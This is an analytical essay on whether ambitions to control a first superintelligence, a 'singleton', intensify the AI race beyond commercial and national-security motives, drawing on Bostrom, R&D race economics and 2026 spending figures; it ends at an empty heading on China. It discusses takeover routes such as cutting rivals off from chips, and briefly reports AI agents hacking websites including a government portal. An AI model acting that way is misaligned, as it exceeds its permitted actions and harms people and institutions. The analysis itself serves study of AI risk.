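# Whether singleton ambitions add to AI racing beyond commercial and military incentives

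## What a singleton ambition is, and what it could add to a race

In an AI race, companies or states hurry to build more capable AI systems than their rivals. Companies want customers, revenue and investment, and governments worry that a rival with better AI could attack or coerce them. Beyond these familiar reasons, some observers suspect that certain developers and governments may want to control the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and through it the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A singleton ambition, or dominance aim, is the aim of becoming, controlling or building that decision-maker, whether for its own sake or to keep someone worse from doing so.

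Insiders take the possibility seriously too. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in April 2026 of a "ring of power" dynamic that makes people do crazy things (PC Gamer, *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*). Even if someone does hold such an ambition, it is hard to say how much it adds to the race, because the market and the fear of foreign rivals would push developers forward anyway.

### Singletons and decisive advantages

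In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. He meant the definition to be broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. A singleton could contain as many independent people with conflicting goals as a liberal democracy does.

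All the variants can solve coordination problems on a global scale, and the first such problem on Bostrom's list is the dangerous arms race. A person may therefore want a singleton because it would end arms races, yet race to get one. Bostrom also warned that a bad singleton might last for ever, because it would have no neighbours. When a single state goes wrong, its neighbours can overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy.

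A technological lead is one route to a singleton. In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 78), Bostrom called a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority in technology and in other respects that would let an AI project achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the dominant party may also have to withstand every later attack.

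In Bostrom's account, whether any project could get far enough ahead to form a singleton depends heavily on the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. He estimates that in six twentieth-century technologies that the superpowers regarded as strategically important, the nearest follower trailed the leader by very approximately 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A lead of a few months is enough to finish a takeoff lasting days or weeks before anyone else starts, but if the takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether even being first to AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work) would bring complete domination over the losers.

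Bostrom also treats it as a separate question whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to suppress its competitors and form a singleton. Readers discussed this in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the forum LessWrong, using the early American nuclear monopoly as a test case. Joshua Fox thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year, but chose not to. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Larks added that a government offered even odds of world hegemony or its own destruction would probably decline. These forum comments don't settle the historical question, but they illustrate the difference between being able to dominate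 and being willing to. Likewise, a developer's pursuit of a decisive lead does not show what it would do with one.

### Four aims under one name

Talk of "controlling superintelligence" conflates at least four aims. The simplest is personal or corporate rule, in which a founder or company keeps control of the AI and decides what everyone else may do. People usually mention this aim to warn about others. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* (September 2026) quotes posts in which Altman imagined one person or company using an extraordinarily powerful AI "to impress their worldview onto everyone else". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* rejects this aim in a sentence opposing power concentrated among "a few companies, governments, or individuals". That sentence is weak evidence either way, since a company that wanted to rule would publish it too.

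Building an AI that governs by itself is a different project, because the builder need not want to give any orders. Bostrom described a machine that people would hardly notice, which would guarantee security or a few other background conditions and leave everything else alone. On LessWrong, Sebastian Hagen suggested a machine instructed to "let human development continue normally, except for blocking existential catastrophes". Such a machine would have modest goals, but another commenter in KatjaGrace's thread objected that it would have to remain superior to every AI that came after it. Its builders would therefore have a strong reason to finish first.

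Someone may also want to use AI to stop all other projects by force, without wanting to run anything afterwards. Altman described a version of this to his staff in October 2026 as one of three ways the race might end. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, one developer would be first to build a system that improves itself, would gain a growing economic lead, and would then cut its rivals off from the chips they use to train their models, the equivalent of melting those chips. Altman named this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called it terrible and said he had included it only to make the analysis complete. Such an aim tends to expand as it is carried out, because governments can rebuild chip factories. A developer that wants the stop to last has to keep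 policing the world, and by then it holds much of the power that defines a singleton.

The last of the four is to keep one country or coalition the strongest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on the coming decade of AI were reportedly read in Washington, asked whether the free world could "maintain our preeminence over the authoritarian powers". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this passage to capture the essence of the case for racing. Preeminence is less than a singleton, because the strongest country can still face threats that it cannot prevent. A country has a singleton ambition when it wants a lead that nobody could ever challenge.

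These aims give developers different incentives. An American official who wants the United States to be dominant can be content whichever American laboratory wins, so his aim gives OpenAI no reason to outrun Anthropic. A founder who wants to rule does have a reason to outrun other American laboratories. People who want only to stop other projects might accept a treaty with inspectors, since it might achieve the same result. People building an AI to govern would lose everything if it had the wrong goals, so they have a reason to go slowly unless they expect the next team to be even more careless.

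### Wanting, believing and fearing

A developer can race as if it wanted to dominate when it only believes that the winner will take everything, or only fears that someone else wants to dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which expresses the belief. A president could write this because he wants to rule the world or because he is afraid of losing. Some writers hold that the first state or private group to reach superintelligence could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues argue that this possibility alone, even without any wish to dominate, risks setting off an intense security dilemma, in which steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind.

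Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing, which they reject, as resting on four assumptions: someone can build AGI soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not has a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage; and some other actor is already racing or is likely to. None of these assumptions is a desire to rule, so a government could accept all four, race as fast as it could, win, and then gladly share power.

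Business competitors also often fear that one of their rivals will gain control. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) covered an interview in which Altman worried that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and that nobody else would have a say. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported a belief that he meant Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The fear may be sincere, but it is also a convenient thing to say about a competitor.

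A company that cares only for profit can look much like one with a singleton ambition. If its directors expect the first superintelligence to capture every market worth having, and suspect a rival of planning to cut off everyone else's chips, they will spend as much as they can and resist delay, even if they have no wish to govern anybody. Altman's October briefing is hard to interpret for the same reason. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* reports that he rejected the one-company ending but also told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground. Ordinary commercial motives would explain the second remark, as would fear of a rival or an ambition he preferred not to admit. Fear of a rival becomes a singleton ambition when a company decides that it can be safe only by dominating everyone else, and sets out to do so.

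### Race intensity and the removal test

Race intensity is how hard developers compete, measured by what they spend, how fast they move, how much safety they give up, and how unwilling they are to stop. A single score would hide too much, because a motive can change one measure without changing another. If a company already spends every dollar investors will give it, a dominance aim cannot raise its budget but may well determine whether it agrees to pause. The profit motive can drive enormous spending and still leave a company willing to accept a common rule that limits every developer's pace at once, since such a rule would save money and might leave market shares roughly as they are. Safety is the least predictable of the four measures, because an aspiring ruler gains by being first but has no use for a machine that escapes control.

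We can find what the ambition adds by asking how each measure would change if the dominance aim, the wish to be, own or build the singleton, disappeared while commercial and security incentives stayed the same. The answer depends on who gives up the aim. If only one developer does, it may still fear the others, and its behaviour may hardly change. If all of them do, the fear of a rival's rule no longer has a basis, though it may fade slowly because developers can't verify each other's aims.

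A payoff table from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helps show what removing singleton ambitions could change. On the pro-racing view, each of two parties gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Only the order of the numbers matters. The step from 3 to 4 is the temptation to win, and the step from 0 to 2 is protection against losing. Suppose the temptation consists entirely of a wish to dominate. Without that wish, the payoff for racing alone drops below 3, so a party that trusts the other to hold back does better by holding back too. A party that expects the other to race still gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races. Removing the wish would therefore make an agreement not to race stable, but would not by itself produce one. If profit or security were enough to keep the payoff for racing alone above 3, removing the wish would not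 change the order of the payoffs.

The test measures the effect of one motive with the others in place, so the percentages for different motives need not add up to 100%. For example, a laboratory might spend $10 billion a year out of scientific curiosity alone. A commercial incentive might multiply its spending by 4, and a dominance aim by 1.5.

| Motives present, besides curiosity | Yearly spending |
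|---|---|
| None | $10 billion |
| Dominance aim | $15 billion |
| Commercial incentive | $40 billion |
| Both | $60 billion |

Together the two motives add $50 billion in spending. Without the dominance aim, spending falls by $20 billion, or 40% of the increase. Without the commercial incentive, it falls by $45 billion, or 90%. These shares add up to 130% because part of the increase requires both motives, so removing either one eliminates it. Adding each motive separately to a laboratory with neither gives 10% for dominance and 60% for commerce, which leaves out the 30% that requires both. Averaging the two methods gives 25% for dominance and 75% for commerce, but the averages no longer show how much spending would fall if the laboratory gave up the ambition, which is $20 billion.

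A real motive can also add nothing to spending. If chipmakers could supply this laboratory with only $40 billion worth of computing a year, it would buy all of it for commercial reasons alone, and giving up the dominance aim would not change its spending. The aim might still determine whether the laboratory would agree to stop.

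## How hard commercial incentives push by themselves

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI companies would compete very hard even if they had no singleton ambitions and wanted only money. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier. He also notes how often each company mentioned superintelligence, and the count was zero for Amazon and Google. These zeros are poor evidence about private motives, since a company that hoped to rule the world would be unlikely to tell its shareholders, but they suggest that both companies could defend record spending as ordinary business.

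### From customers to a race

A company that wants to sell frontier AI has to pay most of its costs, including chips, data centres and training, before it receives any money from customers. Training costs the same whether or not the model sells. According to figures Fitzgerald quotes, about 65% of Google's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last between seven and forty. Larger companies have an advantage because a company with twice the revenue can cover the same training bill more easily and has more left for the next model.

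Leads tend to be short because rivals release comparable models and business customers can often switch suppliers without rebuilding much. Even a fast-growing company has to keep improving its products. Anthropic released faster versions of two of its models in November, one of them also cheaper, while it was marketing its shares to investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic targets $1.4 tn valuation in IPO, eyes $90.4 billion fundraise* links the lower price to customers who were cutting back on AI.

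Google's search business shows what a company risks by falling behind its rivals in AI. Its revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and only 12% in the third, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that investors fear AI is taking business from it. Google's managers admit that AI answers and the company's Gemini chatbot do not yet earn as much advertising money as the old search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Google is therefore spending heavily on a product that for now earns less than the one it may replace, which makes commercial sense if a competitor would otherwise replace Google's search.

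Investors add to the pressure because they pay for growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it reached $33.24 billion, though the company still made an operating loss, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and at about $1.5 trillion six months later. Slowing down is expensive for a company valued this highly because, if growth stalls, the shares fall, employees who hold them become poorer, and the next data centre is harder to finance.

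Anthropic's seven founders have some protection from commercial pressure. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that they jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Other shareholders therefore cannot outvote them on those matters for going slowly, though they can still sell their shares. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Yet the limits he had proposed in September depended on the whole industry joining in, as Umoh pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, even if its founders are willing to go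 slowly.

### Why the racers spend too much

Economists worked out decades ago why companies in this position overspend. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, imagined a number of identical firms trying to make the same invention. Each firm pays a sum *x* at the start, which buys it a success rate of *h(x)* per year. The first to succeed gets a reward worth *V/r* on that day, where *r* is the interest rate, and the others get nothing. If *a* is the combined success rate of all its rivals, a firm's expected profit is

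*(V/r) × h(x) / (a + r + h(x)) − x*

Each firm picks the *x* that maximizes this, taking *a* as given. It counts its own gain from being faster but ignores how its speed lowers the other firms' chances of winning. Firms that chose together would count that loss too, so each would spend less. Loury proved this for any given number of competing firms.

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion on the day of success, and the interest rate is 10%. Suppose also that a firm's yearly success rate is one tenth of the square root of its spending in billions of dollars, so $4 billion buys a rate of 0.2. The best joint plan is for each firm to spend $4 billion.

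| | Each firm spends | Each firm's expected profit | Average wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | $4 billion | $36 billion | 30 months |
| One holds back, one races | $4 billion and $12.4 billion | $27 billion and $42 billion | 22 months |
| Both race | $12.3 billion | $31 billion | 17 months |

Racing triples the two firms' spending, brings the invention forward by about a year, and leaves both firms poorer. A firm that went back to spending $4 billion while the other raced would lose nearly $5 billion more, so neither has reason to stop alone. With four firms, each spends less, about $8.9 billion, but the first success comes sooner, after ten months on average. Loury found that, in general, more rivals mean less spending per firm and an earlier invention. He also found that too many firms enter. If research becomes more efficient up to a certain scale, new firms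 keep joining until nobody expects a profit.

None of these firms wants to rule anything or dislikes the others, so overspending and haste alone are not signs of a singleton ambition.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, reached a similar result by comparing how fast firms do research, how many laboratories they run and how much risk they take. Competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the best level for society, and firms can end up doing research too fast while taking too little risk. "Risk" here means trying uncertain lines of research, not causing accidents. They also showed that under certain conditions a monopolist profits from innovating first to keep potential competitors out, so a dominant company can race simply to protect its monopoly profits.

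The theory fits AI imperfectly. In Loury's model, firms that lose the race get nothing, whereas several AI companies can sell to the same market at once, which weakens the incentive to be first. Research spending that is excessive for the firms may also benefit everyone else. Gilbert, in a review of research on competition and innovation, reports that society usually gains more from research than the companies that pay for it. In most industries that would be a reason to welcome the race, but Loury's model leaves out accidents, and an AI company that hurries may harm people who are neither its investors nor its customers.

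### The sums in 2026

The four largest spenders expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, and he thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion for 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon, for instance, also runs shops and warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, set aside $88.1 billion for 2026 and plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027.

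Developers have turned to the stock market to pay for the race. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all planning very large share offerings. SpaceX listed in June and Anthropic in November. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they ended the day 17% above the offer price.

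| Company | Valuation | Money from shares | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price, including staff shares and options | $81.3 billion from the offering (Hindustan Times) and $26 billion from a private sale (The Korea Times) | Filings and market prices |
| OpenAI | $852 billion in May (Los Angeles Times); $1.25 trillion sought in October (AI Central) | About $20 billion sought; listing put off until 2027 | Press reports |
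| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.77 trillion at its June listing (AI Central) | $75 billion, or $86.2 billion with extra shares (Business Standard) | Press accounts of a public offering |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Anthropic's revenue for 2023 to 2025 falls under the American rule that an auditor must check the annual accounts in a prospectus. Companies don't normally have interim accounts audited, so Anthropic's 2026 figures and the quarterly figures from Amazon and the others are the companies' own. Plans for 2027 are forecasts. The terms OpenAI sought in October come from a Financial Times report about a private deal, and a private valuation is the price that a few investors agree to pay. SpaceX's valuation covers its rockets and satellites as well as its AI laboratory.

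Most of Anthropic's net loss of about $104 billion in nine months was a $94.3 billion accounting charge, mostly because notes that investors can exchange for shares became more valuable as the company did. The operating loss was $1.26 billion, down from $5.22 billion a year before, according to CIOL. AI Central records an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, but Anthropic seems to have returned to a loss in the third. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) gives a first-half loss of $693 million, and subtracting that from the nine-month operating loss implies a third-quarter loss of nearly $570 million.

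Executives defend the spending by pointing to what they would lose by holding back. Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" in remarks reproduced by Fitzgerald. He granted that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, but said the opportunity does not allow it. He believes Amazon's cloud business could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", as Chittum reports. In May 2025, when OpenAI was planning to remove its limit on investors' profits, Sam Altman expressed surprise at how many people wanted to use AI tools and said he wanted easier access to capital (Fortune, 2025). Executives who have already committed the money will naturally defend the decision, but a company that turns away paying customers does have a plain reason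 to build more.

By the autumn many shareholders disagreed. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its results, a loss of $500 billion in market value, and Amazon's fell about 7%. In a Bank of America survey of fund managers in November, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. If managers are spending more than their shareholders want, pressure from investors can't fully explain the spending. Perhaps the managers know more about demand than the shareholders do. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none of them planned to cut their AI budget. But some managers may also fear falling behind, or want a larger company than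 their shareholders would choose, and a wish to dominate would produce the same disagreement.

### What more money cannot buy quickly

Microsoft spent less than it had planned in the third quarter, although it had the customers and money to spend more. It lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity, and a stronger desire to win would not have sped up those deliveries.

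Chips and memory come from a few suppliers, and AI companies try to reserve them years ahead. The buyers in Anthropic's private share sale included Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which design AI processors; TSMC, which manufactures them; and Micron, which makes memory. SpaceX agreed to a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers, Cyprus Mail reports. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, and it has also signed long-term energy agreements. These contracts move a company ahead of other buyers, but they do not shorten the overall wait for supplies this year.

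Electricity has become a political problem as well as a technical one. Business Standard reported that AI shares fell sharply in early November because investors expected politicians who had promised tougher regulation of data centres to drive up costs. When a town refuses a data centre, the company can't build there, whether it is seeking profit or power.

Capital looked almost unlimited at the start of the boom, but it is now getting scarcer too. In the first nine months of 2026, the four largest companies spent $496.7 billion on equipment and buildings, while their operations generated $498 billion in cash, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144.3 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion on buying back their own shares in the same months of 2025, and nothing in 2026. The companies can keep investing,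 but they increasingly rely on outside funding. These four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds over the nine months, LaC News24 reports. Alphabet also plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta $95 billion.

Limited supplies of chips and electricity affect how much a singleton ambition could add to the race. If every developer suddenly wanted to win twice as badly, they would at first bid against each other for the same supplies, and prices would rise much faster than the amount of computing. A single developer could still do better by outbidding its rivals, but only by taking chips they would otherwise have bought. Over several years the extra money would matter more, because suppliers build factories when they trust the orders. Anthropic's backers are already arranging future supply in this way. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone have organised a $63 billion company that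 will buy Broadcom's AI processors and lease them to Anthropic from 2027.

A motive stronger than profit can change how a developer uses the computing it already has. Imagine a laboratory with 100,000 chips that uses 60,000 to serve customers and 40,000 for research. If it moves 20,000 from customers to research, it increases its research computing by half without buying more chips, but loses a third of the computing that earns it money. A laboratory that cares only about profit will do this if it expects the resulting models to earn back the lost sales. One that wants to control the first superintelligence might go further and accept losses that no later product would repay. Outsiders seldom see how laboratories divide their computing, so this effect would be hard to detect even if it were large.

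### Dominance in the share price

Commercial motives may be less separate from the wish for dominance than this account has so far assumed. Investors who buy shares in an AI company may be paying partly for the chance that it will end up with no serious rivals. If so, some of the money behind the commercial race is there only because people expect a dominant winner, and an estimate that attributes all of it to ordinary business would understate the dominance motive.

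Altman once said that if OpenAI succeeded in building AGI, "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". A light cone is the region of space and time that light setting out from here could ever reach, so he meant more or less everything. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) dates the remark to 2020, but its own note cites a recording of an interview posted on 18 May 2019. Altman added that such a prize was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". OpenAI's 2019 structure was meant to address this danger by limiting its first investors to 100 times what they had put in and assigning anything above that to its nonprofit parent. The idea evidently stayed with him, as The Information's *Altman On Dyson Spheres, Colonizing the 'Light Cone'* cites a person who had heard him discuss colonising the light cone. But that report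 relies on one unnamed source, and wanting humanity to settle the stars doesn't imply wanting to own them.

The limit on profits offers some evidence about what OpenAI's investors hoped for, because it costs them nothing unless the company does so well that returns exceed it. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would drop the limit, it explained that the arrangement had made sense when "it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" (quoted in Olson (2025), *OpenAI's choice is not a relief*). By OpenAI's account, then, the limit made sense for a future with a single winner, which now seemed less likely. But Hedley and colleagues also cite reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on OpenAI removing the limit. Investors who thought enormous returns impossible would have had little reason to insist on this. Still, they may have only wanted an ordinary company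 that would be easier to list, so the condition suggests a dominance premium but doesn't prove one.

A chance of dominance could add a lot to a company's value even if investors think dominance unlikely. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion as one competitor among several and would be worth $50 trillion if it had no rivals. A 2% chance of that outcome raises its value to $1.98 trillion, almost double. The company can then raise about twice as much money by selling the same fraction of its shares, and can spend it on computing, even if its leaders have never wanted to dominate anyone.

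We can't tell from actual prices how much of this is going on. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year, so a valuation of $2 trillion is some 29 times its yearly revenue. Investors at that price could be betting that the company will take over the world, but ordinary growth could also justify it. If revenue grew sixfold, to about $400 billion a year, and the company kept a quarter of it as profit, it would be worth $2 trillion at 20 times profit. Investors may be too hopeful, but they need to believe only that Anthropic could become a company like Alphabet, which already has revenue of about half a trillion dollars a year and has plenty of rivals.

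Shareholders also have a reason not to pay for a singleton in the full sense. Their shares have value because courts make companies respect shareholders' rights, and a founder or an AI that no court could overrule would not have to pay dividends. Investors can sensibly pay for market dominance within a working legal system, which is a commercial aim, though an alarming one. The premium is therefore stronger evidence of belief in a winner-takes-all market than of anyone's desire to govern.

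The other reply is that customers now pay for much of the race. The largest companies covered nearly all their investment in 2026 with cash from operations, much of it from search, advertising, software and shopping. Anthropic's operating loss was under 4% of its revenue. If investors stopped expecting one company to dominate AI, Amazon would still have cloud customers waiting for capacity and would probably keep building, though perhaps more slowly.

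This reply is weaker for frontier laboratories, which have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic has about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for computing. Roughly $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which is slightly more than its present yearly revenue, before staff and other costs. Some of that revenue also depends on the race. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing, and The Korea Times reports a wider worry that much of the industry's growth comes from money circulating among the same companies. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include other laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers.

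OpenAI's fundraising in October suggests how much companies like it depend on investors' expectations. Technology shares fell steeply that month, and OpenAI cut the sum it was seeking from $30 billion to about $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by AI Central. OpenAI sought less because investors had become less willing to pay for expected future profits, and nothing in the report suggests that its leaders had become less ambitious.

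## National security, and where it becomes a bid for dominance

Governments have non-commercial reasons to want better AI. Intelligence agencies collect more recordings, photographs and messages than their staff can read, and armies want drones that keep flying when the enemy jams the radio. A government with no wish to rule anyone would still want these things, and would want them before its enemies had them. Some governments talk as if they also want to dominate other countries, and it is hard to tell how much of their AI effort would continue without that ambition.

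### The ordinary military case

Cyber operations give governments a strong reason to hurry, because the first to have an AI that finds unknown software flaws can use it both to repair its own systems and to break into other people's. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have already hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If agents can do this when they are out of control, a hostile government directing them could presumably do more damage.

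Nuclear deterrence is another reason to keep up with a rival's AI. A country deters a nuclear attack partly by hiding missiles and submarines that could strike back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI-run intelligence could find them. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues, who cite him, add that even a mistaken fear of a first strike can make a government quicker to launch its own weapons. A government that matches its rival's AI can at least judge whether its submarines are still hidden.

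Governments also fear depending on a rival's technology. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese AI models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and it worked. The committee found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that no American open-weight model competes with them at the price customers want to pay. A country can meet this danger with a good model of its own, even if that model is neither the best in the world nor the only one.

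### What states pay for, and what they control

The Pentagon spends very little on frontier AI compared with private companies. In the summer of 2025 it awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The total, at most $800 million, is about a tenth of 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend in 2026. This comparison leaves out secret programmes, later contracts, weapons that contain AI, and ordinary cloud services, but even defence orders fifty times as large would equal only 5% or 6% of the four companies' spending.

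States have more influence through what they permit and forbid. The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China, though not consistently. Rendall and colleagues note that it allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips there under certain conditions. Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and the Commerce Department has issued a rule to stop this, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). At home, the White House's *AI Action Plan* website lists a July 2025 order to speed up federal permits for data centres and another to promote exports of American AI. Permits may help developers more than money would, since many are short of sites and electricity.

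Washington has also used its powers against an American developer. RedState's *Trump* (2026) recounts that in June the administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds, and that the Pentagon had already barred the company from government use. The administration put keeping a capability from others ahead of the commercial interest in selling it, which it would not have done if it cared only about its companies' growth.

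The government can also promote AI development by declining to regulate it. This costs the Treasury nothing and may speed development more than a Pentagon contract would. In August, the administration persuaded all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, to accept the nonbinding Carolina Principles, which urge governments to avoid creating new AI regulators and to save new rules for demonstrated harms. Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) approves of this free-market approach.

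Companies also use national security arguments when they lobby. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has argued that certain rules, such as those on copyrighted material, would damage America's chances against China. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, writing in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They compare such lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. Some of the apparent national security motive for racing is therefore commercial, and should not be counted again as a separate reason for the state to race.

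### From security to supremacy

A government seeks security if some level of strength would satisfy it even while its rivals stayed strong, and supremacy if it would be satisfied only when they were weaker. Offering it a limit on AI that left both sides equal and let each inspect the other could help show which it wants. A government seeking security would accept if it trusted the inspections. Refusal would therefore not prove that a government wanted supremacy, because it might doubt that the inspections would work.

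The boldest official proposal for a state race came in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, voted for the report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a level others would call superintelligence. Congress would fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The state would then get chips ahead of other buyers, a priority that money can't quickly buy at present.

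Both measures would speed up the project, but neither would set a point at which to stop. The commissioners described China as trying to displace the United States as "the leading global power", so they feared losing first place. Only one country can hold first place, and an effort to defend it looks much like an effort to dominate to the country in second. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also less reassuring than they may have intended. The Americans began that project because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany would not have one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all his colleagues carried on.

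The proposal had a receptive audience. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners and described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Trump nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. That July, Trump went further in the epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), calling it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

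Taken literally, this is close to a singleton ambition. But the White House also gave a much more modest explanation on the plan's website, predicting that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. Dominance in that sense resembles the position of the dollar, which is lucrative and gives Washington influence but leaves other governments in charge of their own countries. Computer Weekly noted that the plan also makes a comparison with the race to the Moon. The United States won that race, but the Soviet Union remained a superpower for another two decades.

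Trump's remarks of September 2026 are also hard to interpret, because he did not say what winning at AI would mean or what would happen to the losers. On 13 September, a day after Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that America was leading China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". According to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he worried about giving up the American edge and thought winning would help with the risks. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

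His later references to "superintelligence" are weaker evidence than they appear. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence". When Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that America leads the world in superintelligence, he was speaking of an industry that already exists, and not necessarily of a plan to build a machine that could rule. He did tell them that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Together, these statements show that he wants to stay ahead indefinitely, which is more than security requires, but not that he wants to put every other country under American control.

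### What China's leaders appear to want

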